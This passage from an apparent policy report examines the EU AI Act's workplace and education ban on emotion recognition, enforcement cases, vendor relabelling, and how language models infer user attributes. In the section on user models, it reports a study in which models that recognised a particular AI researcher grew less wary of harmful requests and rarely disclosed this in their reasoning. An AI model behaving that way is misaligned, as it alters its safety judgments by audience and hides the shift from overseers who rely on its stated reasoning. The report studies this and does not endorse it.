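| Denmark | The Agency for Digital Government supervises the ban | Digitaliseringsstyrelsen |
| Ireland | The enterprise minister is the contact point, and several regulators share the work | European Commission; Cabas Arráiz |
| Italy | The National Cybersecurity Agency is the contact point, and several regulators share the work | European Commission; Cabas Arráiz |
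| Spain | A new agency for AI has the main role, though its designation was not final in April | European Commission; Cabas Arráiz |
| Netherlands | The data protection authority has the main role, but the Commission's list named no contact point in April | European Commission; Cabas Arráiz |
| Bulgaria | No defined structure in September | Cabas Arráiz |

A body named on a map may not have legal powers, let alone inspectors. Cabas Arráiz traced 60 of the 72 entries to primary sources such as laws and decrees, but the other 12 rest on weaker evidence.

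Even Denmark, which was early with the prohibitions, fell behind on the rest of the Act. A bill to set up supervision of the other rules lapsed with the March 2026 election. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reports that Denmark had no authority to supervise the transparency duties when they took effect in August. Johan Busse, who chairs the Danish Data Ethics Council, objected that someone who found an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain. The same gap affects legal emotion recognition. A Danish worker could report a banned system, but not an employer that used an exempt safety system without telling staff.

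Marcelin notes that researchers expect this decentralised model to produce uneven enforcement. Under the GDPR, national authorities must follow a common procedure in cross-border cases. Authorities under the AI Act can cooperate and propose joint investigations, but until the Court of Justice decides, they may still disagree on whether the mood feature in meeting software sold in twenty countries is banned.

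### The Budapest Bank case

The Budapest Bank case shows what data protection law could do three years before the ban. The bank recorded customer service calls and used AI software to search the recordings for keywords, estimate the speakers' emotional state and rank the calls, so that staff knew which customers to call back first. The bank hoped to prevent complaints, keep dissatisfied customers from leaving and check service quality.

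The Hungarian data protection authority found that the bank's privacy notice mentioned quality control in general terms but gave callers no meaningful information about the voice analysis, and that callers had no effective way to object. As its legal basis, the bank cited its legitimate interests, which under the GDPR can justify processing without consent if they outweigh the interests of the people concerned. But it had not weighed those interests properly or considered its employees' position separately. The bank had recognised in its own impact assessment that the analysis was high-risk, but did little to reduce the risk.

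The authority fined the bank 250 million forints (about €670,000), its highest fine at the time. It also ordered the bank to comply with the GDPR and, in particular, to stop analysing emotions. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the authority's reasoning about subordinate employees clearly resembles the reasoning behind the ban.

Unlike the ban, the decision protected the bank's customers as well as its staff. But the authority had to examine the bank's notices, legal basis and assessments one by one, and a bank with better paperwork might have defended at least part of the system. Under the ban, an employer cannot justify scoring its agents' voices by weighing its interests against theirs. The maximum fine has also risen, from €20 million or 4% of turnover under the GDPR to €35 million or 7%.

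### What authorities have done since 2025

No fine under the ban was on public record by early December 2026. The closest case is an Italian warning to Myndoor, a start-up near Milan that sells a stress-detection plug-in for the workplace chat services Slack and Microsoft Teams. Employers buy the plug-in, and employees decide whether to activate it. Once activated, it estimates their stress from the text of their messages.

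Myndoor offered employers a weekly report on the workforce as a whole, not results for individuals, and only if at least ten employees had activated the plug-in. PPC Land's *Italy warns AI startup Slack stress-detection plug-in may violate two EU laws* (2026) says that the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, opened its investigation after press reports and inspected the company in June 2025. It turned out that only one client had ever received a report, and that client could not have identified anyone from it.

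In its *Provvedimento del 14 maggio 2026* (2026), the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali found too little evidence of an actual violation by Myndoor and imposed no fine. But it could not rule out that a future client might work out who was behind the figures in the company's reports, especially in a small organisation. It formally warned Myndoor that giving such reports to employers would probably break data protection law, and told it to prevent employers from gaining access to the data, even indirectly. Italian employment law has long barred employers from collecting information about workers that is irrelevant to the job, and the Garante put psychological stress in that category.

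The Garante cited the ban in support of its decision, which PPC Land calls one of the first in Europe to invoke the GDPR and the AI Act together against a workplace product. But the formal warning rests on the GDPR and Italy's privacy code. It could hardly rest on the ban alone, because the plug-in analyses written messages, which the Commission considers outside the ban. The Garante seems to have treated Article 5(1)(f) as confirming a broader principle that employers should not receive AI inferences about how their staff feel. Workers whose employers analyse their messages may therefore get more protection from data protection and employment law than from the ban.

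The Danish agency has gone furthest in looking for prohibited practices. In September 2026 it announced that it had completed its first inspections, in telemarketing among other sectors (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026)). Telemarketing is a sensible place to look for software that scores agents' voices. But the agency is also responsible for the prohibitions on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people, which are just as relevant to sales calls, so the inspections are only weak evidence about how this particular ban is enforced.

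On 31 October 2024, three months before the ban took effect, the Dutch data protection authority opened a consultation on how to interpret it, and received comments until December. Respondents found the line between emotions and physical states unclear, and the authority favoured a broad interpretation. In July 2025 it called emotion recognition "dubious and risky" and asked for strict regulation, according to MLex's *Using AI for emotion recognition is ‘risky,’ Dutch privacy regulator warns* (2025). It was also concerned about emotion recognition in customer service, smartwatches and language models, which the ban mostly doesn't cover. Dutch employers have a fair idea of their main regulator's views, but don't know how it would treat an employer that broke the ban.

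*The Empathy Ban*, from the newsletter uncx (2026), claims that France's data protection authority, the CNIL, made emotion inference an enforcement priority for 2026, with a focus on recruitment. The claim is unconfirmed. The newsletter cites no CNIL document, and it gives 2 August 2026 as the deadline for the high-risk duties, which the EU had just postponed. Even if the claim is true, it means only that the CNIL plans to inspect.

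The lack of fines is so far little indication of whether employers comply. The Act's rules for market surveillance authorities have applied only since August 2026, and investigations take time. The Garante took almost a year to issue a warning after inspecting Myndoor. Some supporters of the workplace ban prefer it to a rule about use because it should be easier to enforce, but they have no results yet to support this. No court has yet ruled on the Commission's interpretation.

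Another possible reason for the lack of fines is that there are few breaches. *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance* (Stan, 2026) cites an OECD survey in which 67% of US firms used software to sanction workers, compared with 4% in Europe. If European employers are more cautious about automated discipline, they may also be more cautious about emotion recognition. But the survey did not measure emotion recognition, and some employers may use it without knowing.

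### Why breaches are hard to find

Employers rarely buy emotion recognition as a separate product. A call centre buys a package that records calls, routes them to agents and checks whether agents have read out the required legal text, and a mood score may be one setting among hundreds. The contract and invoice may not mention the score, so an inspector would have to open the administrator's settings to find it. An employer with a few days' warning could switch it off first, though old logs and reports might still show that it had been on.

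The people whom the ban protects usually cannot tell when the software is being used on them. A job applicant who fails a video interview is told about the rejection but not about any score for enthusiasm. EPIC told the Dutch authority that people are often unaware of automated systems, particularly those that screen applicants and students. The Act's duty to inform people about emotion recognition does not solve this problem, since an employer that uses a banned system is unlikely to announce it. Anyone can complain, but this right is therefore useful mainly to people who find out about the system some other way.

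EPIC adds that employers and schools may also be unaware of a product's shortcomings because of deceptive advertising. A school might switch on an "engagement" feature in its video-lesson software without realising that it analyses pupils' faces. That would still breach the ban, but nobody at the school would know there was anything to report.

Inspectors also have to rely heavily on what vendors write. The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A vendor can call a product a safety tool in all three, or rename a feature without changing the software. The documents may be enough to judge the vendor, but they do not show what an employer does with the product. To find out whether a fatigue alarm also reports bored drivers to their manager, an inspector has to look at the manager's screen.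 Sales material can also count against a vendor, because a vendor's promise in a brochure to reveal how a team really feels is good evidence of a banned purpose.

The inspector must also show that the software is AI. Most of the sanctioning tools in the OECD survey were not AI, which is why Stan suggests that the Act may miss most workplace surveillance. A program that flags every call above a fixed volume follows a simple rule that a person wrote, so it probably falls outside the Act even if managers treat loud agents as angry. Multimodal models are clearly AI, but it is hard to tell whether they relied on an agent's voice or words.

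For these reasons, authorities depend on outsiders to tell them where to look. Journalists led the Garante to Myndoor. Workers can sometimes provide leads too, by demanding to see the data their employer holds about them.

### The dispute over data access

The GDPR gives everyone the right to ask an organisation for a copy of their personal data and for information about how it uses that data. An emotion score linked to a particular call-centre agent is personal data, so she can ask for everything her employer's call software has recorded about her, even if she doesn't know what the product is called or whether it has a mood feature. If the reply includes "calmness" scores, she has strong evidence for a complaint.

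Employers can be fined for answering such requests badly. In March 2026 the Garante fined an insurance company €50,000 after a former employee complained about its response to one, according to Simmons & Simmons' *What changes for data controllers after the Italian DPA's decision* (2026). But a request reveals only what the organisation still holds and can link to the person. Myndoor deletes messages after analysing them and says it identifies users only by an anonymous number, so an employee might learn very little.

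The Commission has proposed to narrow this right as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR among other laws. The package is separate from the AI Act amendments of July 2026, and the European Parliament was still discussing it in November. Turki (2026) explains in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* that organisations could resist requests that serve purposes other than data protection. For example, an employer could refuse a worker's request because it was meant to gather evidence for an employment dispute.

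Writing for the European Trade Union Institute, Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec asked what would have happened under the proposed rules in four past cases where workers had won in court or regulators had acted. In one case, six Uber drivers had asked for their data and for information about how the company's systems matched them with passengers, set prices and used ratings. Drivers for Ola, another ride-hailing company, brought a similar case. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered both companies to disclose specified data and meaningful information about some of their automated decisions.

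The researchers conclude that drivers would find it harder to get the same result under the new rules. Drivers might have to make more specific requests, contest refusals or pay for a lawyer to see information the company already had. These conclusions are informed guesses, because they depend on how courts would apply a text that Parliament may still change. Even so, a request that must be more specific is less useful to someone who does not know what the employer is measuring. Ponce Del Castillo warns that workers whose employers monitor them illegally may have no way to prove it.

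The Commission defends the package as a way to simplify the law and make European companies more competitive. It estimates that the whole package will save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, but it did not carry out a full impact assessment. Employers can also argue on principle that the right of access exists so that people can check how organisations handle their data, and that courts have their own rules for obtaining evidence. For example, a dismissed manager may ask for ten years of emails more to get a better settlement than to protect their privacy.

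The effect on the ban depends largely on what would count as a data protection purpose. The right of access is meant to let an agent find out whether her employer secretly scores her voice. But if she also wants to challenge a warning she received for her tone on the phone, the employer could call that her real purpose. The GDPR already lets organisations refuse requests that are manifestly unfounded or excessive, so the change would matter most for reasonable requests from workers in conflict with their employer. These workers are also the most likely to suspect that a system is measuring them.

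## How companies responded

A ban can lead vendors to stop selling a product, rename it, or produce the same score from data that the law does not cover. Emotion recognition vendors have responded in several ways, but few explain why. The two best-known withdrawals came years before the ban applied, so they show what vendors may do without one.

### HireVue and Microsoft

HireVue, an American company, sells software for video job interviews. Applicants record their answers, and a model estimates from the recording how well they would do the job. In January 2021 the company announced that new versions of the model would no longer analyse faces. HireVue's explanation, given in *Industry leadership* (Zuloaga, 2021), was that software had become so good at analysing language that visual data added little to the predictions. *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* (Maurer, 2021) reports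 that the company had already removed the feature in March 2020.

HireVue was also under pressure from a complaint that EPIC had filed with the US Federal Trade Commission a year before the announcement. In it, EPIC called HireVue's claims to measure "psychological traits" and "emotional intelligence" unproven and invasive (EPIC, 2021). The law firm Paul Hastings describes the change as a response to that complaint. Both explanations may be true, since a company can easily give up a feature that adds little and attracts complaints. *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (Kahn, 2021) reports that only about 20% of HireVue's customers used the predictive scoring, so the commercial risk was also limited.

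After HireVue stopped analysing applicants' faces, its software still used their intonation and behaviour as well as their words, according to WIRED's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021). The company had moved from faces towards language four years before the ban, for a technical reason unrelated to European law. A vendor that makes the same move today may be doing so for the same reason.

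Microsoft followed in June 2022, announcing that Face, its cloud service for analysing images of faces, would stop inferring emotions, age, gender and several other attributes. New customers lost access at once, and existing customers had until 30 June 2023. Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* cited privacy, the lack of an agreed definition of emotions, and the difficulty of linking expressions to feelings across regions and groups of people. The company kept the technology for accessibility products such as Seeing AI, an app for blind people.

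Microsoft's withdrawal applied only to its Face service, according to the Emotional AI Lab's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"*. For other systems that infer emotions, Microsoft promised only careful analysis.

The ban, which applied from February 2025, cannot have caused either decision. HireVue made its announcement three months before the Commission proposed the AI Act, and the proposal did not contain the ban. When Microsoft acted, the EU's data protection bodies had already called for a prohibition, but Parliament did not vote for one until a year later. Microsoft's doubts about the science closely resemble those in Recital 44 of the Act. The same research and public criticism probably influenced both the company and the lawmakers.

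### A vendor that left Europe and came back

MorphCast sells software that analyses facial expressions through a webcam. In a policy statement last updated on 29 May 2026, MorphCast (2026) says it has "resumed" offering its products in the EU, but does not say when or why it stopped. It refers to a proposal to delay the high-risk duties, and that delay became law in July. The delay helps vendors whose customers analyse shoppers or audiences, but not those whose customers analyse employees, because the ban had already applied for more than a year. The high-risk duties may therefore have deterred MorphCast more than the ban did.

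The company also stresses that its core technology was on the market before the Act entered into force and has barely changed since. This could spare it the high-risk duties, which mostly do not apply to older systems, but the ban covers older systems too.

MorphCast leaves legal compliance largely to its customers. Under terms of use that took effect in March, MorphCast (2026) forbids customers to infer workers' emotions for decisions about employment, discipline, performance or dismissal. This clause is narrower than the ban, which applies whatever the employer does with the result. MorphCast still sells a Zoom plug-in that reports participants' attention, engagement and emotions during a meeting. A manager in the EU who used it just to follow the team's mood would break the ban but not the clause. Other clauses require customers to obey the AI Act in general, so the contract does not permit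 this use, but a customer who read only the list of prohibited practices could easily think it did.

MorphCast would also find it hard to notice a breach, because its software analyses faces on the user's own device and sends the company no individual results. MorphCast can ask customers how they use the product, but it must rely on them to answer honestly.

MorphCast's software checks its authorisation when it starts and does not run in countries the company has excluded. Vendors can therefore switch off emotion recognition in Europe without changing the product elsewhere. In *EU AI Act Shock*, an opinion piece in the trade press, Scott (2026) claims that a handful of vendors have quietly removed mood and engagement displays from their European versions and kept transcription, but that many others still sell features that are illegal in the EU. Scott names no vendor in either group, so readers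 cannot check either claim.

### "Emotion" becomes "experience"

Call-centre software offers the clearest example of new wording. In a press release, Cogito (2022) advertised "Emotion AI software" that extracted more than 200 signals from every call. Verint, which now owns Cogito, instead sells a "CX/EX Scoring Bot" that scores customer and employee experience. Verint launched the bot in December 2024, two months before the ban applied, and promised insight into "agent satisfaction". On its current product page, Verint offers both scores in real time for every call and does not mention European rules.

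The timing is suggestive, but "employee experience" may simply be the agent's counterpart to "customer experience", a standard term in the industry. Verint also advertised insight into "the emotional connection between customers and agents", so it was hardly hiding the product's purpose.

If the software estimates agents' satisfaction from their voices, the new label does not make it legal in the EU, because Recital 18 lists satisfaction as an emotion.

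The same label can also cover both lawful and unlawful products. Fisher (2026) notes in *Could Your Contact Center's Sentiment Tool Break EU Rules?* that vendors use "sentiment", "tone", "engagement" and "empathy" for different functions. A sentiment score may count negative words in a transcript, or it may infer anger from the pitch of a voice. Webex, a Cisco communications brand, offers separate sentiment scores for customers and agents. A buyer cannot tell from that description whether the agent's score is legal in Europe. Fisher advises asking vendors what data the tool uses and exactly what it infers.

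### Scoring the transcript

Some vendors have published explanations of why the ban does not apply to them. They rely on the exclusion of written text.

The call-centre company Genesys describes two functions in *How does the EU emotion AI ban affect customer sentiment analysis*. One scores customers' phrases as positive or negative, and the other evaluates agents' language for empathy and emotional intelligence. Genesys says the ban does not cover either function because both use transcripts and no biometric data.

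EdgeTier sells software for checking the quality of customer service. Its *EU Artificial Intelligence Act 2024* compares the product with each condition of the ban and makes two separate arguments. Like Genesys, EdgeTier says that it analyses only text. It also says that it does not infer what agents feel. The software labels recommended wording, such as an assurance that the agent understands the caller's feelings, as "Empathetic phrasing", whatever the agent feels.

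The second argument would matter if the Court of Justice rejected the Commission's exclusion of text. A product that estimated agents' frustration from their chat messages might then be illegal, while one that checked for polite phrases could still be lawful. EdgeTier weakens its case slightly by calling the function "emotion detection" on the same page.

EdgeTier adds that people decide how to act on the results and that no score automatically affects pay or promotion. This has little bearing on the ban, but it matters for the high-risk rules on employment, which can still apply if supervisors rely heavily on the scores.

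Neither company says it previously analysed agents' voices. Their explanations show that text analysis is legally convenient, but not that the ban caused anyone to adopt it. HireVue is still the best-documented case of a vendor moving towards language analysis, and it did so before the ban.

For agents, the change may matter less than the law suggests, since they may simply learn to repeat the phrases that score well.

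### Customers on the same call

When the ban stopped vendors from analysing staff, many could continue analysing customers because their software already covered both sides of a call. Genesys, Webex and Verint all offer customer scores as well as agent scores. Scott describes a typical system as a single engine that analyses both speakers and produces results for each. In Europe, the simplest way to comply is to switch off the analysis of agents.

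That leaves callers exposed to the same errors. Fisher describes a bank customer who rings about an unfamiliar transaction, speaking quickly in a shaky voice. The software labels the caller "frustrated" and sends the call to a team whose job is to stop customers from leaving. The caller may be frightened of fraud and needs a different kind of help. Fisher accepts that the technology could also help people in distress, for example by getting a bereaved customer to a skilled agent sooner. It is unknown whether the ban has increased this kind of analysis, since vendors had good commercial reasons to sell it anyway.

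### Safety, research and education

Rights groups expected vendors to relabel their products as safety tools. MorphCast's terms of use make this possible, but a customer that relies on the medical or safety exemption must document the purpose in writing beforehand, show that the analysis is necessary and proportionate, and obtain explicit consent from everyone concerned. Because the customer, not the vendor, claims the exemption, the vendor can keep selling one general product without presenting it as a safety device.

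iMotions, a company that sells software for studying human behaviour, has taken a different approach. iMotions accepts that its face and voice analysis counts as emotion recognition, but argues that the ban does not cover research. When students take part in an experiment, the company reasons, nobody is analysing them in their role as students. It makes the same argument for employees who take part in studies by their company's research division.

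The argument fits the purpose of the ban when a laboratory recruits volunteers who have no other connection with the researchers. It is weaker when lecturers recruit from their own courses, or when the volunteer's employer runs the study, because the imbalance of power remains. iMotions advises against using its software in lectures, tests and exams, and notes that the Act contains no general exception for research. The Act does exempt AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, but a commercial product that companies also use to test advertisements may not qualify. iMotions wrote its statement before the Commission published its Guidelines, and said it might revise the statement.

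There is little public evidence on whether makers of classroom and exam software have changed their products. MorphCast's terms also leave a gap in education. They forbid customers to infer students' emotions for grading, admission or discipline, or for "mandatory engagement scoring". The word "mandatory" suggests that voluntary scoring is acceptable. But the Commission treats software that infers students' attention as banned, so a school that offered pupils an optional engagement score would take a considerable risk.

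### OpenAI's rule for its customers

A company that sells a general-purpose model cannot easily remove its ability to infer emotions, because the same model that summarises a meeting can also be asked who seemed annoyed. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) instead forbid customers from using that ability at work and in education, except where a medical or safety reason requires it.

Of the responses described here, OpenAI's has the clearest link to the ban. Its rule covers the same two settings and has the same two exceptions as Article 5(1)(f). OpenAI updated its policies on 29 January 2025, four days before the ban applied, to "clarify prohibitions under applicable laws". The changelog does not list the prohibitions, but given the date and wording, the AI Act was almost certainly one of those laws. On its help page *Complying with the EU AI Act's Prohibited Practices Requirements*, the company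 also tells customers not to use its services for practices that the Act prohibits.

OpenAI's rule is broader than the ban because it applies worldwide and is not limited to biometric data. An employer that used an OpenAI model to score frustration in employees' chat messages would be outside the ban, on the Commission's interpretation, but would appear to break OpenAI's policy. A teacher who used a model to infer from pupils' essays which of them were unhappy would also appear to break the policy, unless there was a medical or safety reason.

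A contract is weaker than a law in other respects. OpenAI says that it monitors compliance and can withdraw access, but it cannot easily recognise every violation, because a request to summarise the tone of a conversation might come from a novelist or a personnel manager. Employees whose feelings a manager has analysed are not parties to the contract, and may never learn which model the manager used.

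### The late release of ChatGPT's voice mode

In September 2024 OpenAI released Advanced Voice, which lets people talk to ChatGPT and hear it reply in a natural-sounding voice. It was not yet available in the EU, the UK, Switzerland, Iceland, Norway or Liechtenstein. Many commentators blamed the delay on the AI Act's ban on emotion recognition, but OpenAI denied that the Act was the reason.

The theory that the Act had delayed ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode in Europe began with a plausible reading of the law. BGR's *Why I Still Can't Use Advanced Voice Mode* (2024) quoted an X post arguing that the feature was illegal in European workplaces and schools because it could recognise a user's emotions, but noted that OpenAI had not given a reason. Windows Central's *ChatGPT's human-like Advanced Voice Mode feature can say "Sorry I'm late"* said the feature was unavailable "presumably" because of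 the Act. By November, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) was citing reports that OpenAI itself had attributed the delay to the Act.

OpenAI had rejected the explanation, telling a journalist that the Act had not yet been enacted, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI's Advanced Voice mode is unavailable in the EU* (2024). That was inaccurate because the Act had entered into force in August, although the ban would not apply for another four months. OpenAI said that some places require "additional external reviews" before a launch, but did not specify which reviews.

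The order of the release also counts against the theory. On 1 October, OpenAI announced that Enterprise, Edu and Team accounts would get the feature worldwide that week, according to LatestLY's *OpenAI Rolling Out ChatGPT Advanced Voice Mode for Enterprise, Edu and Teams* (2024). European subscribers to Plus, the version for individuals, had to wait until 22 October, according to TechRadar's *Finally, Europe can use ChatGPT Advanced Voice mode without a VPN* (2024). The ban covers workplaces and education institutions, so a company worried about it would have held back the business and education accounts, but OpenAI released those first.

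The ban also does not explain the list of countries well, because the list includes the UK and Switzerland, where the AI Act is not law. Both have data protection laws similar to the EU's, so a privacy review would explain the list better, although OpenAI has not confirmed this. Commentators inferred the link between the delay and the ban, and most of the evidence is against it.

### What employers did after the polygraph ban

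American employers faced a similar restriction when Congress passed the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988. Private employers were then giving an estimated two million polygraph tests a year. A polygraph records breathing, pulse and sweating while an examiner asks questions, and the examiner infers from the changes whether the person is lying. Like emotion recognition, polygraph testing uses measurements of the body to infer a state of mind that it cannot observe.

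The Act bars most private employers even from requesting a lie-detector test, and from punishing anyone who refuses one. It defines a lie detector as a device used to judge a person's honesty, and names voice stress analysers as well as polygraphs. Private employers may use a polygraph, but no other device, in three situations:

- Security companies may test applicants for certain guarding jobs.
- Companies that make or distribute controlled drugs may test applicants who would have access to them.
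- Any employer may test an employee whom it reasonably suspects of involvement in a specific theft or similar loss.

Even in these cases, the employer cannot rely on the test result alone to reject or dismiss someone.

Because the Act covers devices, it leaves out written integrity tests. Some of these questionnaires ask applicants, for example, whether they have ever stolen from an employer or how severely a company should punish theft. Others measure personality traits supposedly linked to honesty. The tests were decades old by 1988, and one of the best known came from John Reid, a polygraph examiner. They became an obvious substitute once the polygraph was off limits, and by 1990 thousands of American businesses were using them.

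Congress asked its research agency, the Office of Technology Assessment, whether integrity tests worked. In *The Use of Integrity Tests for Pre-Employment Screening* (1990), the agency concluded that existing research neither clearly supported nor refuted the claim that the tests predict dishonest behaviour. Test publishers had produced much of the evidence themselves. Researchers also had no good way to check the tests' predictions, because employers never catch most of the people who steal. Studies of emotion recognition have a similar problem, because researchers have no good way to check what people feel.

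The polygraph ban achieved its aim, as routine polygraph tests largely disappeared from private hiring. But employers still wanted to know who was honest, and they could turn to integrity tests, whose accuracy was also in doubt. The EU ban creates the same opportunity because it excludes text, which leaves employers able to run employees' messages through sentiment tools. The European case is more worrying because these employees may not know that anyone is testing them, whereas applicants who fill in an integrity test can see the questions and choose their answers.

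### A lie-detector law and a video interview

Massachusetts has a broader lie-detector law of its own, which covers any device, mechanism or written examination that purports to detect deception or assess a person's honesty. The test's purpose matters more than the equipment, so an employer cannot avoid the law by replacing a polygraph with a questionnaire.

In *Baker v. CVS Health*, Brendan Baker used this law to sue the pharmacy chain CVS, where he had applied for a job. His application included a HireVue video interview with questions about integrity. He alleged that software from the emotion recognition company Affectiva analysed applicants' facial expressions, eye contact and tone of voice, and that CVS used the results to judge their honesty. Massachusetts also requires job applications to state that lie-detector tests are illegal, and Baker complained that he had not received this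 notice.

In February 2024 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so the decision does not establish what the software did. The case ended without a ruling on whether the interview was a lie-detector test, but it showed that a polygraph-era law could plausibly cover AI that lawmakers had not imagined when they wrote it.

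The case also shows that such a law helps applicants only if the employer uses the software to judge honesty. The law would probably not cover an interview that scored enthusiasm from the same faces and voices. The EU ban, by contrast, covers enthusiasm inferred from a face but not dishonesty inferred from a written answer.

Affectiva's technology remained on the market in the US. Local governments objected that some of the tools in California's bill sounded like science fiction. In April 2026 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that vendors were already selling them, and used Affectiva's technology as an example.

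### How to tell whether the ban caused a change

The ban may not have caused every product change that followed it. Language models have made text analysis cheaper and better since 2021, which gives vendors a reason to stop analyzing voices and faces in every country. Lawsuits, takeovers and bad publicity also lead vendors to change their products. Vendors' websites list the functions they offer but do not show which ones employers turn on.

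Comparing several uses of the same product before and after February 2025 would provide better evidence. For example, if a call-centre vendor disclosed how many customers in the EU and the US had activated each function, the data would help separate the effects of the ban from those of better language models.

| Function | If the ban caused the change | If better language models caused it |
|---|---|---|
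| Scoring agents' voices in the EU | Falls sharply | Falls |
| Scoring agents' voices in the US | Changes little | Falls |
| Scoring customers' voices in the EU | Changes little, or rises | Falls |
| Scoring agents' text in the EU | May rise as a substitute | Rises |

The second and third rows are the most informative, because the ban does not apply to either use. If voice scoring declined only for agents in the EU, better language models would be unlikely to explain it, but if it declined everywhere, the ban might have had little to do with it.

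Comparing the EU with the US could underestimate the ban's effect, because the ban may also reduce emotion recognition in the US. OpenAI applies its rule worldwide, and other companies may also prefer to offer one product instead of two. Researchers would need to check release notes and internal records to learn why vendors made each change.

Some of this information is already available. Archived websites can show when a vendor changed its wording, and old contracts can show when it restricted a function in Europe. Market surveillance authorities can demand technical documentation that outsiders cannot see. If these authorities published when vendors disabled voice scoring and what the vendors sold in its place, researchers could begin to distinguish vendors that complied from those that only relabelled their products.

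## What AI assistants infer about their users

AI assistants infer things about their users as a by-product of answering them, whereas vendors build emotion recognition deliberately. *Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "implicit personalisation" for cases where a language model infers a user's background from cues in the prompt and tailors its answer to match. The user may not have mentioned that background, and usually cannot see what the model inferred.

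### Three places for a user model

A user model is whatever an assistant represents or stores about the person it is talking to. Part of it is in the numbers that the language model computes as it processes a conversation. The model learns to represent users this way during training, without a programmer specifying it, because information about a writer helps to predict what the writer will say next. This part of the user model exists only while the language model is running, unless someone records the numbers.

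An assistant can store a note from one conversation, such as "works in a call centre", and add it to the text that the model receives in the next. The company can also run a separate classifier that scans messages for signs of, for example, suicidal intent and triggers a different response when it finds them.

| Place | What the user can see | What the company can see | What a regulator could examine |
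|---|---|---|---|
| Internal activity | Nothing, in ordinary products | Whatever its researchers build tools to read | The same, with access to the model |
| Stored memory | The entries that the product displays | Everything stored | Stored entries and the rules for creating them |
| Separate classifier | Usually only its effects, such as a helpline message | Scores, thresholds and error rates | Documentation, test data and logs |

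Users can most easily inspect an assistant's memory, since ChatGPT and similar products let them read and delete saved entries. But *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) warns against confusing memory with inference. If a woman asks ChatGPT to help her write to her manager for sick leave, the product may save the fact that she asked. The model can also infer her role at work, her relationship with the manager and something about her health, and these inferences need not appear in the list of saved facts.

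Even a complete memory file would not show which entries shaped a particular answer. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) describes assistants that select different parts of the same stored information for each request. An outsider can still learn something from the answers. For example, an assistant that keeps suggesting cheap hotels has probably stored or inferred something about its user's income.

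Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning doesn't reliably show what they have inferred about the user. *User awareness in frontier models*, a 2026 study by the research group Transluce, examined how models behave when they recognise their user as a particular AI researcher. Models including Claude Sonnet 5 could become less suspicious of potentially harmful requests, or report less confidence about their own behaviour, and they rarely acknowledged this in their reasoning.

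### How a probe reads a user attribute

In 2024 researchers at Harvard University built a dashboard for a chatbot based on Meta's language model Llama 2. During a conversation it displayed what the model appeared to have inferred about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and users could change these estimates. In Slashdot's *People Should Know About the 'Beliefs' LLMs Form About Them While Conversing*, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain says it was weird to watch the dials turn as he talked. The researchers could build the dashboard because anyone can download Llama 2's parameters. Outsiders cannot build one for a model that its developer keeps on its own servers.

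The dashboard relies on linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as their input. Researchers train a probe in four steps:

1. They collect conversations in which they know the attribute. *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (2025), for example, used 2,500 synthetic dialogues in which users disclosed their gender, race and class.
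2. They run each conversation through the model and record its activations, the numbers computed at each layer. One layer of a small Llama model produces 4,096 numbers for each word or part of a word.
3. An algorithm finds a weight for each number, so that the weighted sum is high for rich users, say, and low for poor ones. If *h* stands for the activations, *w* for the weights and *b* for a constant, the score is *w·h + b*.
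4. They test the probe on conversations that it has not seen.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. To find out, researchers shift the activations in the direction of *w* and check whether the answers change. *What gives you away*, an online article that repeats the Harvard method on a different model, gives the practical example of a model that infers that a user is poor and leaves out the more expensive flights without being asked. It also reports that the model forms such impressions after the first message.

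In *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues in the Harvard group later found consistent evidence of the same four attributes in several other models with public parameters, so the user model was not unique to Llama 2.

However, a probe trained on prompts in which users state their attributes outright may mostly learn to recognise such statements. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes this way in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*. The probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 on similar prompts, where 1 is the best possible score, but only about 0.4 on natural conversations.

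Holmov and colleagues therefore used the model's own answers as labels. They asked the model multiple-choice questions about the user in each of about 58,000 real conversations and adversarial prompts. They then compressed the model's activations into 128 numbers, chosen so that a copy of the model that had never seen the conversation would give the same answers. Probes that read these numbers scored between 0.66 and 0.68 on natural conversations. The comparison favours the new method somewhat, because the test also treated the model's own answers as correct.

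One of the 13 attributes was the user's perceived emotional state, with the options neutral, stressed, frustrated, angry, sad and excited. The method shows which of these the model attributes to the user, not what the user feels. Software trained on observers' labels for faces has the same limitation, except that here the judgment is the model's rather than an observer's.

### Representations of emotion

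Emotions expressed in text can be clearly detected in a model's activations. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes can reliably distinguish emotions, and according to *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025), probes trained on one kind of text work well on others. But the emotion in the text may not be the user's, as when a calm novelist asks for help with a furious character.

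The most detailed study of this problem comes from Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who felt one of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations and subtracted the average across all emotions. They call the resulting direction an emotion vector.

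The vectors respond to the meaning of a passage as well as its wording. In one test, a user said they felt great after taking a painkiller and asked for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from safe to life-threatening without changing any other words, the "terrified" vector became more active. The user had expressed no fear, so the vector reflected the danger of the situation.

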